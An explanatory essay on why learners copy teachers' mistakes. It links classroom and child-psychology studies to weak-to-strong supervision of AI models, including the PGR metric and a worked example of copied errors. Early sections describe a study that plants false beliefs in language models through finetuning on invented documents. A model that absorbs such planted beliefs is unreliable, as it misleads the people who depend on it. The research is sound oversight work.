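# Why capable learners copy their teachers' mistakes, and what this means for weak supervision of strong AI models

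## What does it mean for a learner to inherit a mistake?

A pupil who studies a teacher's answers may learn the wrong ones along with the right ones. Education researchers have looked for this effect in classrooms, often in school science, and developmental psychologists have studied when young children go along with adults who are plainly wrong. Since 2023, AI researchers have run a related experiment in which they train a capable model on answers from a less capable one and measure how many of the wrong answers the capable model repeats.

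The AI experiment was motivated by a practical problem with human ratings. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which human raters couldn't reliably judge. Some of the raters' judgments would be wrong, and training on them could teach the model to repeat their mistakes.

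So under what conditions does a learner copy an error, and do pupils and AI models share those conditions? To answer that, one first has to pin down what copying an error is, because the phrase covers several different things. (Machine-learning papers call the model in training a "student". To keep the two cases apart, "pupil" here always means a human learner and "student" always means a model.)

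### Misconceptions

A misconception is a stable belief that conflicts with the accepted account of a subject and produces predictable wrong answers. Researchers often use the word more loosely, and *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, an article on biology education research, notes that many authors never define it. In *A misconception about misconceptions?*, Taber illustrates the trouble this causes with a published list of six "misconceptions" about the atom, one of which is that pupils do not clearly understand the concept of an orbital. He points out that all six are difficulties rather than beliefs. A pupil with no idea what an orbital is will give scattered wrong answers, or none, but one who believes that every atom after helium needs exactly eight outer electrons for a full shell will say each time, wrongly, that a chloride ion has a full outer shell.

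Taber has seen the rule of eight stated outright in textbooks for 14- to 16-year-olds. A pupil who understands and believes such a textbook comes away with a misconception, which is a clear case of an inherited mistake. Many other misconceptions start elsewhere, often in an intuitive idea that leads the pupil to misread a correct lesson.

### Repeating, believing, and being wrong already

Suppose a teacher makes a mistake and a pupil later gives the same wrong answer. The pupil may only be repeating what the teacher seems to want, or may now believe the answer. The pupil may also have believed it before the lesson began, in which case the teacher didn't cause the mistake.

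Even very young children can repeat a mistake without believing it. Corriveau and Harris (2010), in *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, asked three- and four-year-olds which of three lines was the longest. The children always answered correctly on their own, but sometimes gave a wrong answer after hearing several adults agree on it. When they then faced a practical problem, choosing the longest strip to build a bridge, the children relied on what they saw, including those who had just deferred to the adults.

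Psychologists distinguish public compliance, which is agreeing outwardly, from private conformity, which is agreeing inwardly. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, cite an experiment in which four-year-olds went along with a majority 31.5% of the time when they answered aloud but 9.3% of the time when they pointed in private. Most of the spoken agreement was therefore compliance, perhaps out of politeness. Sun and Yu's own experiment suggests that private opinions can change too. Six-year-olds who saw other children's ratings of faces still leaned towards those ratings a day later. The shift was small, and faces have no correct rating, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors.

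The easiest possibility to overlook is that the pupil was already wrong. Yates and Marek (2014), in *Teachers teaching misconceptions*, surveyed 35 biology teachers in Oklahoma high schools and 536 of their pupils on 23 statements about evolution. One statement was "Individual organisms adapt to their environments", which the survey counts as a misconception because in evolution populations adapt, over generations. About 43% of the teachers agreed with it, as did 81.5% of the pupils before the course and 77% afterwards. Without the figure from before the course, a reader might well blame the teachers for the pupils' mistake. Over the whole survey, the average pupil held 8.98 misconceptions before the course and 9.46 afterwards. A count taken only at the end would therefore attribute about nine misconceptions per pupil to the teaching, even though pupils started with about that many, if not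 necessarily the same ones.

In the strict sense, a pupil inherits a mistake when the teacher makes it, the pupil did not already hold it and would not have arrived at it anyway, and the pupil keeps making it when there is nobody to please. To show all of this, a researcher needs to test the pupil before the lesson, record what the teacher said or believes, compare the pupil with others who had a different teacher, and test the pupil again later in private. A single test after the lesson shows only that the pupil gives the wrong answer.

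### How a model learns from labels

Modern AI models learn in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns a broad base of information. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, targeted set of data, such as radiological images. In the kind of finetuning discussed here, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. Whenever the model's output differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal connections to bring its output closer to the label, whether or not the label is correct.

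The difference between repeating and believing has a rough counterpart in models, whether or not models can believe anything. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in language models, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). They then looked for three signs of belief: using the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, such as writing code for a smart oven; keeping to the claim when challenged; and having internal representations of the claim that resemble those of true statements.

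When the researchers only put the claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in related tasks but often dropped it under pressure. Finetuning the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated the claim as true usually made it hold to the claim much more firmly. There were still odd cases, including one that recalls the children and their bridge. A model finetuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

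### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the learner. Nobody can yet run that experiment with humans supervising a model that outperforms them across the board, so they let a small model stand in for the humans. The set-up yields three scores on the same test:

- The **weak supervisor** is a small pretrained model that the researchers finetune on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. Its score is the weak performance. It then answers a fresh set of questions, and its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
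- The **strong student** is a larger pretrained model that the researchers finetune on the weak labels. It never sees the ground truth.
- The **strong ceiling** is the score of the same large model when the researchers finetune it on ground truth instead. It stands for what the model can do with a faultless teacher.

The student's score usually falls between the other two. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, says how far along it falls:

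PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it learns as well from the weak labels as it would have from correct ones, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still used the measure to score training methods that AI agents had devised.

In practice, students nearly always beat their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls this counterintuitive because the strong model is trained explicitly to fit the weak labels, yet does more than imitate them. With unlimited data, a student that matched its supervisor perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of 0. Pretraining is the most likely explanation for the effect. Burns and colleagues argue that the weak supervisor doesn't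 have to teach the strong model anything new, and only has to draw out an ability it already has.

### Beating the teacher while copying its mistakes

A student that beats its supervisor can still have copied most of the supervisor's mistakes. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Take a test of 100 yes/no questions on which the supervisor is right 70 times. The student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 95% of the questions that the supervisor gets right, and on 60% of the 30 that it gets wrong. (The halves below are averages over many such tests.)

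| | Student gives the same answer | Student gives the opposite answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 66.5 (student right) | 3.5 (student wrong) | 70 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 (student wrong) | 12 (student right) | 30 |
| Total | 84.5 | 15.5 | 100 |

The student scores 66.5 + 12 = 78.5, compared with its supervisor's 70. If the strong ceiling is 90, the PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.425. Yet the student repeated 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. It scored higher because it corrected the other 12 and got wrong only 3.5 of the questions the supervisor had answered correctly. A student that got none of those questions wrong could copy 29 of the 30 mistakes and still score one point more than the supervisor.

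Agreement, the share of questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is 84.5% here. The supervisor has only 70 right answers, so at least 14.5 of the shared answers must be wrong. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a warning sign, and Burns and colleagues read it that way in their own results. This lower bound holds for any kind of question, but on a yes/no test we can also calculate the exact number of copied mistakes. Agreement is the right answers the student kept plus the mistakes it copied, while the student's score is the right answers it kept plus the mistakes it corrected. Subtracting the score from agreement gives 84.5 − 78.5 = 6, so the student copied 6 more mistakes than it corrected. The supervisor made 30 mistakes in total, so the student copied 18 and corrected 12.

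PGR alone would not have shown this. Another student might keep only 59.5 of the supervisor's right answers and copy 11 of its mistakes. It would have the same score of 78.5 and the same PGR of 0.425, but its agreement would be 70.5%. Low agreement does not rule out copying either. A student that keeps 56 of the right answers and copies 12 mistakes agrees with its supervisor on 68 questions, which is fewer than the supervisor gets right.

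As with the Oklahoma pupils, a shared mistake need not come from the supervisor. With a ceiling of 90, the strong model gets 10 questions wrong even after training on correct labels, and on a yes/no test two wrong answers to the same question always match. If those 10 were spread evenly across the test, only 3 would be among the supervisor's 30 mistakes. If the two models find the same questions hard, all 10 might be. So at least 8 of the 18 shared mistakes are ones the strong model avoids when trained on correct labels, and the true number may be much higher. It is fair to call all 18 "copied" as long as the word means only that the answers match. Finding out what the model represents internally takes tests like those of Slocum and colleagues.

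### Random and systematic errors

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose two teachers mark the same 100 subtraction sums, and each marks 70 correctly. One is tired, and his 30 errors are scattered through the pile. The other believes you always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so that 52 − 27 makes 35. She wrongly marks all 30 sums that need borrowing, ticking answers like 35 and crossing answers like 25.

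A learner could be given either teacher's marked pile and asked to work out from the ticks and crosses how subtraction works. In the tired teacher's pile, ordinary subtraction explains 70 of the marks, and the learner could reproduce the rest only by memorising them. His mistakes are random errors, which nothing in the question predicts. In his colleague's pile, the wrong rule explains all 100 marks. Her mistakes are systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a learner could pick up, and a learner who is good at finding patterns is more likely to do so. Such a learner might avoid adopting the wrong rule if they already knew how to subtract.

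Burns and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on models. They made several sets of equally accurate labels, flipping labels at random in one set and the labels of the longest questions in another. The students' results varied widely with the kind of error.

What counts as a pattern also depends on the learner. Suppose the tired teacher made all his slips after ten at night. Someone who knew when he marked each sum could predict the slips, but to a pupil who sees only the sums, they would be effectively random. Summarising earlier theory, Li and Cai (2026) say in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student model inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent, and may filter out the rest. Their own proofs cover only linear learners, a simple class. For these learners, they show that knowing exactly how large several supervisors' errors are, and how much the errors overlap,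 can be insufficient to determine whether a given student will do better or worse than the supervisors.

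## Do pupils really pick up their teachers' misconceptions?

In their Oklahoma study, *Teachers teaching misconceptions*, Yates and Marek collected most of the data needed to test whether teachers pass on their misconceptions. They knew what each teacher believed, what the pupils believed before and after the course, and how other teachers' pupils fared. Their results, like those of larger studies, suggest that pupils learn less from teachers who know less. The evidence that pupils adopt a teacher's particular mistakes is much weaker.

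### What changed in Oklahoma

The teachers filled in the survey in May 2010. That autumn, each gave it to one class in the first week of term and again after the lessons on evolution or at the end of the course. Teachers and pupils could agree or disagree with each of the 23 statements, strongly or somewhat, or choose "undecided/never heard of it". Some statements were true and others false, so a misconception could show up as agreement or disagreement.

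Pupils gained about half a misconception on average, with 259 ending with more than they started with, 216 with fewer, and 61 with the same number. "Undecided" answers fell from 3.92 per pupil to 2.15. The share of pupils who rated their own knowledge of evolution as good or excellent doubled, from about 18% to 36%.

The average pupil left the course more confident, as Yates and Marek conclude, but their claim that pupils also became less competent is doubtful. The count of misconceptions rises when a pupil moves from "undecided" to a wrong answer, but doesn't fall when a pupil moves from "undecided" to a right one. The published averages imply that right answers rose too, from about 10.0 per pupil to 11.3, a larger rise than in wrong answers. Pupils took a side more often after the course, and when they did, they were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 47% before.

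The study also had no comparison group that went without the lessons, so it can't establish that they caused the change. One class was an accidental exception, because its teacher reported spending no hours on evolution. Its 17 pupils finished with one misconception fewer on average, the best result in the study. A single class proves little about teaching, but it does show that a class average can move by twice the overall rise for reasons unrelated to lessons on evolution.

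### Looking for the teachers' own mistakes

Yates and Marek split the teachers into two halves by survey score. Pupils of the higher-scoring teachers gained 0.20 misconceptions on average, and pupils of the lower-scoring teachers gained 0.82. Pupils also tended to finish with lower scores when their teacher held more misconceptions, but the number of misconceptions a teacher held accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in pupils' final scores.

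Even a strong relationship between the total number of misconceptions held by teachers and by their pupils would not have shown copying. A teacher with ten misconceptions about evolution probably explains the subject badly, and the pupils could form ten misconceptions that the teacher doesn't hold.

A better test is to look at each statement separately. For each misconception, Yates and Marek compared how the share of pupils holding it changed among those whose teacher held it and among those whose teacher did not. They could do this for 22 of the 23 statements, since no teacher held the remaining misconception. If teachers were passing on their own errors, pupils of the mistaken teachers should have done worse than the other pupils on most statements. They did worse on ten, better on ten, and the same on two.

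Two of the differences were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Twelve teachers disagreed with the statement "There exists a large amount of evidence supporting the theory of evolution". In their classes, the share of pupils holding this misconception rose by 22 percentage points, while in the other classes it fell by 1 point. Yates and Marek think it highly probable that the misconception passed from teacher to pupil. But five teachers agreed that a scientific theory can be classified as a "best guess" or "hunch", and in their classes the share of pupils with that misconception fell by 19 points, compared with 1 point in the other classes. If the first result is read as copying, the second still needs an explanation, because those pupils moved away from their teachers' view.

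Chance is a good explanation for the second result. A researcher who makes 22 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. The first result is too strong to dismiss that way, with a p-value of 0.0001 (the probability of a difference at least that large if teachers' beliefs made no difference). Its weakness is that the calculation treated each pupil as a separate piece of evidence, although the pupils came from only 35 classes. Classmates share a teacher, a set of lessons, friends and a town, so 15 pupils in one room are less informative than 15 pupils from 15 rooms. The standard correction multiplies the margin of error by

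√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pupils per class and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between classes rather than within them. Yates and Marek do not report ρ. Their classes averaged about 15 pupils, so if ρ were 0.1, the margin of error would be about 1.5 times as large and the p-value would rise to about 0.02. That would no longer stand out among 22 attempts. A smaller ρ would do less damage, so the result may be real, but its p-value greatly overstates how sure of it one can be.

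Even if the difference is real, the teacher might not have caused it. About 20% of pupils were undecided about the evidence for evolution at the start, and fewer than 9% were at the end. In a town where many adults doubt evolution, an undecided pupil may come to doubt it because of parents or a church, and the teacher may doubt it for the same reason. Comparing each pupil's answers before and after controls for the beliefs pupils started with, but not for the town's influence on those who were undecided. That influence is probably especially strong here, because the statement is more about whether to accept evolution than about how it works.

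Some of the "misconceptions" may also come from the wording. Pupils were supposed to agree that "Evolution cannot cause an organism's traits to change within its lifetime". Laws (2014), in *Archived Comments for: Is Oklahoma really OK?*, a comment on a companion paper, objected that every organism's traits change during its lifetime, because organisms evolved to grow and to respond to their surroundings. A pupil who disagreed with the statement might have thought about it more carefully than the people who wrote the survey. (Laws also believed that disagreement rose after the lessons, but in the 2014 data it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%.) The statement was one of the two that showed no difference between the groups, so dropping it would not affect the case for copying, but it adds a misconception to the tally for about four pupils in ten. The statement that, according to the theory of evolution,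 humans evolved from "monkeys, gorillas, or apes" has a similar problem. The survey counts agreement as a misconception, but biologists do trace humans back to earlier apes.

Finally, the sample was small for comparing teachers with their own pupils, and the teachers were volunteers. *Student Acquisition of Biological Evolution-Related Misconceptions* (Yates, 2011), the dissertation behind the article, reports 76 teachers and 993 pupils as participants, but the comparison covers 35 teachers and 536 pupils. For one statement, about whether population size affects evolution, only one teacher was mistaken.

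### Knowing the answer and knowing the usual mistake

Two larger studies link what a teacher knows about a particular question to what pupils learn about it. In the first, *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, Sadler and colleagues (2013) gave 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 American teachers and 9,556 of their pupils. For each question, the teachers chose the answer they believed was correct, then the wrong answer they expected to be most popular with their pupils.

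A teacher can easily know the right answer without knowing which mistakes pupils make. *Understanding student weaknesses* (Reuell, 2013) reports one of Sadler's examples, in which pupils expect a lamp to dim when someone squeezes its power cord, as if electricity were water in a garden hose. A teacher may know that the lamp won't dim without suspecting that the pupils think it will.

On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half of the pupils who answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer. One of these questions asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns away. Only 17% of pupils chose the correct answer, that the wax turns into invisible gases, and 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. *Understanding Misconceptions*, Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert's account of the study for the AFT, an American teachers' union, reports that teachers answered 82.5% of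 these 12 questions correctly but identified the popular mistake only 42.7% of the time.

On the eight questions without a dominant mistake, pupils gained most when their teacher knew the answer. On the other 12, gains were low unless the teacher could also predict the popular mistake, and even then they were only moderate. Pupils who did badly on a few simple reading and maths questions made no significant progress on these 12, whatever their teacher knew. They may have found the questions too hard, or not tried very hard on a test that didn't count.

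In the second study, *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave 29 questions to 79 high-school biology teachers and 2,749 pupils at the start of a school year, and gave them to the pupils again at the end. They measured the strength of each misconception as the share of all wrong answers that went to the most common wrong answer, instead of sorting the questions into two groups. Unlike Yates and Marek, they also accounted for pupils' earlier answers and for the grouping of pupils into classes.

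The table gives their estimates of how much more likely a pupil was to answer correctly at the end of the year than a similar pupil whose teacher did not know the answer.

| What the teacher knew about the question | Weakest misconceptions | Strongest misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer and the popular mistake | about 8 points | about 20 points |
| Only the right answer | about 8 points | about 10 points |

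A teacher's ability to predict a misconception doubled the advantage when the misconception was strong but brought no extra benefit when it was weak. Pupils whose teachers could predict the mistakes did better on questions with strong misconceptions than on questions with weak ones, while all other pupils did worse on the questions with strong misconceptions.

These teachers may have tackled the misconception in class, but Chen and colleagues did not observe any lessons, and they stress that their study is correlational. They also raise the possibility that some pupils learned only that the popular answer is wrong, which would let them guess among four options instead of five and score slightly better without understanding the subject any better. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by general teaching ability, because it depends on what the teacher knew about each question. Long experience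 doesn't seem to explain it either. Chen and colleagues cite a national study in which an extra year of teaching improved teachers' ability to predict mistakes by less than 1% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread).

### Do lower scores mean copied mistakes?

Most of the teachers who answered incorrectly in the physical-science study had chosen the pupils' most common misconception as the right answer. This is partly why so few of them could predict it, because a teacher who thinks an answer is correct will not name it as the most common mistake. Sadler and Sonnert suggest that such a teacher may teach the concept incorrectly and that pupils may adopt the misconception.

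Their own results give this idea only limited support. On the questions with a popular mistake, gains were low both when the teacher believed the misconception and when the teacher knew the answer but did not expect pupils to hold the misconception. If pupils readily copied their teachers, the first kind of teacher should have done more harm. A simpler explanation is that many pupils already held the misconception when they arrived and neither kind of teacher did much to change it.

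Chen and colleagues' results are more compatible with copying. On the questions with the strongest misconceptions, pupils were about 10 points less likely to be right if their teacher did not know the answer than if the teacher knew it but could not predict the pupils' mistake. In a cruder analysis, which gave each teacher an overall score, the corresponding difference was not significant. Mistaken teachers also seem to have had more pupils who went from right answers to wrong ones. Among pupils who answered a question correctly at the start of the year, about 30% got it wrong at the end if their teacher didn't know the answer, compared with about 20% if the teacher did. Chen and colleagues conjecture that mistaken teachers may "actively and confidently teach the wrong ideas", sometimes undoing what a pupil already knew.

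Lucky guesses could produce the same gap. On a question with five options, some of the pupils who are right at the start have only guessed. A teacher who knows the answer can teach it to some of these pupils, who are then right again in the summer. If the teacher doesn't know the answer, they have to guess again, and most will get it wrong. More pupils would therefore go from right to wrong under teachers who don't know the answer than under those who do, even if none had adopted their teacher's misconception.

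Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing which wrong answers the pupils chose, but Chen and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong in their analysis. Even the full set of answers might not be enough where teacher and pupils favour the same popular mistake, because pupils would often choose it anyway. Cases in which a teacher believes something unusual are more revealing. If only that teacher's pupils shift towards an answer that hardly anyone else picks, they very probably got it from the teacher or from something the teacher gave them.

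The teacher had chosen an unusual wrong answer while correctly predicting the popular one in only 0.9% of Chen and colleagues' pairings of a pupil with a question. The researchers excluded these cases as too few and too strange to be useful, which was reasonable for their question. But with 2,749 pupils and 29 questions, 0.9% is around 700 answers, which would be among the most informative in the data for a study of copying.

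### Does poor knowledge cause poor learning?

Well-informed teachers may work in better schools, or attract pupils whose parents care more about education. Measuring pupils at the start of the year only partly corrects for this, because such pupils may also improve faster. Economists have avoided this problem by comparing each pupil with himself or herself.

Metzler and Woessmann (2010), in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, used a national assessment in Peru that had tested both sixth-grade pupils and their teachers in maths and reading. They concentrated on 4,302 pupils who had the same teacher for both subjects, in schools with only one sixth-grade class. They then asked whether pupils whose teacher was stronger in maths than in reading were themselves stronger in maths than in reading. In simplified form, the calculation is

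pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = β × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects

The subtraction removes anything that affects both subjects equally, including the pupil's family and general ability and the teacher's motivation and skill in explaining things. Because each school had only one class per grade, it also could not assign its mathematically gifted pupils to its best maths teacher. This leaves β, the effect of the teacher's knowledge of the subject.

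The first estimate of β was 0.047, meaning that a teacher who knew one standard deviation more about a subject raised pupils' scores in it by 4.7% of a standard deviation. This estimate is too low because a single test measures a teacher's knowledge imprecisely, and subtracting one imprecise score from another gives an even less precise result. Using the known reliability of the two tests, Metzler and Woessmann calculated that only about 46% of the variation in the measured difference between a teacher's two scores reflected a real difference in knowledge. Dividing 0.047 by 0.46 gives a corrected effect of about 10% of a standard deviation. They estimated that moving a pupil from a teacher at the 5th percentile of subject knowledge to an average one would raise the pupil's score by about 17% of a standard deviation by the end of the year.

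The method does not rule out every other explanation. A teacher who loves maths might both know more of it and spend more time teaching it, or the pupils might already have been keener on one of the subjects. But the estimate barely changed when Metzler and Woessmann controlled for teaching hours and for pupils' motivation in each subject.

In *The Lost Human Capital*, Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2017) report a similar figure for seven African countries. They measured teachers' knowledge by having them mark mock tests, and teachers lost marks for missing pupils' wrong answers. They also compared each pupil's attainment across subjects taught by the same teacher. An increase of one standard deviation in teacher knowledge raised pupils' attainment by 0.09 of a standard deviation after a year, and about half of that effect carried over into the next grade. The effect of a single year is modest,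 but pupils can have poorly informed teachers for several years in a row. Bold and colleagues estimate that if every teacher had mastered the lower-secondary curriculum, the official minimum, pupils would have been about three-quarters of a school year further on after four years.

Both studies give good reason to think that a teacher's ignorance holds pupils back, but neither can show whether the pupils also took on the teacher's errors. The Peruvian tests for teachers and for pupils had no questions in common, so they can't be used to check whether pupils repeated a teacher's wrong answers. A pupil who never learned long division because the teacher couldn't do it would lower the scores just as much as one who had learned the teacher's faulty method.

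### Teaching a mistake on purpose

Researchers can also teach a misconception deliberately and choose who receives it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) did this with 149 learners who knew little physics, in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. They made two videos that were equally long and easy to follow and differed only in how they explained the topic. One gave the scientific explanation, and the other presented a misconception as correct. The video with the misconception fostered what they call an illusion of understanding, the mistaken belief that one has understood a topic. They suggest that a misconception close to everyday experience may even appeal to learners more than the correct explanation does.

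People who feel they have understood a wrong explanation have accepted it, at least for the moment. This experiment is therefore more direct evidence of inherited error than anything from the classroom studies, and it shows that a lesson can be wrong without seeming bad to the learner. But beginners have little knowledge they could use to challenge a video, and watching one video is very different from a year of school.

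Pupils can also learn from other sources during that year. Sadler and Sonnert found that pupils with reasonable reading and maths skills made moderate progress even when their teacher knew neither the right answer nor the popular mistake, and they suggest these pupils may have learned from textbooks, homework or each other. Textbooks can be wrong too, as with the rule of eight outer electrons. Such an error would suit a study of copying better than most teachers' errors, because its wording is on record and a researcher can compare classes that use different books.

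It is well established that pupils learn less when their teachers know less. It is plausible that some also adopt their teachers' mistakes, but the classroom studies do not yet show how often this happens.

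## Why do capable learners copy some errors and repair others?

A pupil can pick up a teacher's mistake without reasoning badly. Most of what teachers say is true, so a pupil who can't check a claim is usually right to believe it, even though this occasionally means accepting an error. Learners can also make fewer mistakes than their teachers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from children who learn a language from parents who use it imperfectly.

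### What a teacher's word is worth

Suppose a pupil gives some scientific rule a 30% chance of being true. The rule is false, but the teacher presents it as true. The pupil thinks the teacher is right about such things 90% of the time, and so would endorse a true rule with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the pupil's new confidence:

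(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The pupil now believes something false, although the calculation was correct. If the pupil had thought the teacher only 60% reliable, the answer would have been 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39, and the pupil would still have thought the rule more likely false than true.

The calculation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the rule is true divided by the probability that it is false:

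new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

Here r is how reliable the pupil believes the teacher to be. A teacher with an r of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one with an r of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. A pupil therefore comes to favour a false rule if their initial confidence in it was above 1 − r, which is 10% for the more trusted teacher and 40% for the other. If the trust is deserved, the more trusted teacher makes fewer mistakes, but pupils are more likely to accept each one.

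The pupil's prior beliefs also matter. If the pupil had given the rule only a 5% chance of being true, hearing it from the 90% teacher would have raised that to just 32%. Prior knowledge can therefore stop a pupil from learning a teacher's mistake, but a pupil with a misconception, who gives the *correct* rule only a 5% chance, will also still think it probably false after hearing it from the same teacher.

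Repetition can make up for low trust. If the 60% teacher states the false rule three times and the pupil counts each statement as separate evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the pupil's confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.59. Counting them separately is reasonable if the teacher's errors are random slips, because nobody is likely to make the same slip three times. But a teacher who holds a misconception will repeat it every time the subject comes up. The second and third statements add no evidence, and the pupil's confidence should have stayed at 0.39, its level after the first statement.

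### Learning from what a teacher leaves out

Teachers also choose what to show, and a pupil can draw conclusions from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) built this into a Bayesian model in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning*. The learner in their model assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and picks examples that will lead the learner to it. The teacher, in turn, picks examples by working out what such a learner would conclude from them. Two formulas describe this:

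P(learner believes h after seeing d) ∝ P(teacher shows d if h is true) × P(h)

P(teacher shows d if h is true) ∝ P(learner believes h after seeing d)^α

In these formulas h is a hypothesis, d is the set of examples, P(h) is the learner's initial confidence in the hypothesis, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Each formula depends on the other, so one starts with a guess and alternates between them until the values stop changing.

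Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which one person taught another the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. Teachers tended to mark opposite corners. Learners who knew a teacher had picked the points tended to infer a rectangle that fitted tightly around them. This would have been a poor inference if the points had been picked at random.

The same reasoning can mislead a learner when the teacher knows less than the learner assumes. Imagine a child who thinks it equally likely that a toy only squeaks or that it both squeaks and lights up. An adult makes it squeak. If this was an accident, the child learns little about the light, because someone who bumps into a toy with both functions might set off only the squeak, say half the time. The chance that the toy only squeaks then rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. But an informed and helpful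 teacher would rarely leave out the light, perhaps one time in ten, so if the squeak was part of a lesson, the chance rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment much like this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*. They gave 85 preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions, one of which was a squeak. The experimenter told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Others saw her make it squeak apparently by accident, saw her cut the lesson short, or saw no demonstration. Children who got the full lesson explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing the lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing it given to an adult.

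The children were right to think that the teacher had chosen what to show. If she had not known about the other functions, they would have stopped looking just as quickly. A pupil can therefore form a false belief ("that's all it does") from a gap in the teacher's knowledge, even though the teacher never said anything untrue.

### How children judge a teacher's reliability

The Bayesian calculation depends heavily on how reliable the pupil thinks the teacher is. Children start to judge this early. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris reported three experiments with 119 three- and four-year-olds. In one, children watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds sought and accepted the name from the person who had been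 accurate, but three-year-olds did not do so reliably. Both age groups preferred someone who knew the names of things to someone who admitted not knowing.

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied how often each informant was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate informant even when that informant was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only if the more accurate informant had made no mistakes. So by age four, children seem to keep something like a running estimate of accuracy, as the calculation requires. But the experiments don't show that they combine this estimate with their other beliefs according to Bayes' rule.

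This ability is less useful in a classroom. The children in these experiments could spot the unreliable speaker because they already knew what a ball was. Pupils can check a teacher only on things they already know, and a biology teacher with a misconception about evolution probably gets nearly all of those right. The pupils therefore have good reason to trust the teacher, and they extend that trust to evolution, where it is misplaced. They also rarely have a second teacher who contradicts the first.

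### Copying steps that do nothing

Children sometimes copy an adult's action even when they can see that it has no effect. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) had a demonstrator use a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then got the reward through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children copied the whole sequence. When the box was transparent, the stick in the top hole could be seen hitting only a barrier. The chimpanzees then mostly left out the useless step, but the children kept doing it.

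Psychologists call this overimitation. Children might do it just to please the adult, which would make it another case of the outward compliance that Corriveau and Harris found in their experiment with lines. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to rule this out in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*. They trained three- to five-year-olds to point out an adult's unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes using both useful and useless actions. They still copied the useless ones, even when the adult had left the room and when the researchers had warned them to watch for silly extra steps. Children who had seen no demonstration seldom performed those steps.

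Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result, and so form a mistaken idea of how the box works. But children largely stopped copying the useless action when it involved a separate object that did not touch the one holding the prize, presumably because the action could no longer look like a cause.

The children may instead have been learning a custom. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) argue for this in *Over-Imitation Is Better Explained by Norm Learning than by Distorted Causal Learning*. Most of the five-year-olds they questioned did not say that the useless action was necessary, though most correctly said that an equally unfamiliar action was necessary. Four-year-olds usually skipped the useless action if an adult had already done it. These children seem to have thought that one was supposed to do the step, without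 believing that it opened the box.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, overimitation is a good example of inherited error, because children pick up a false belief by watching an adult. On Kenward and colleagues' explanation, the children may have no false belief about the box. The interviews don't settle which explanation is right, because young children's accounts of their own behaviour are weak evidence. Both processes could be at work.

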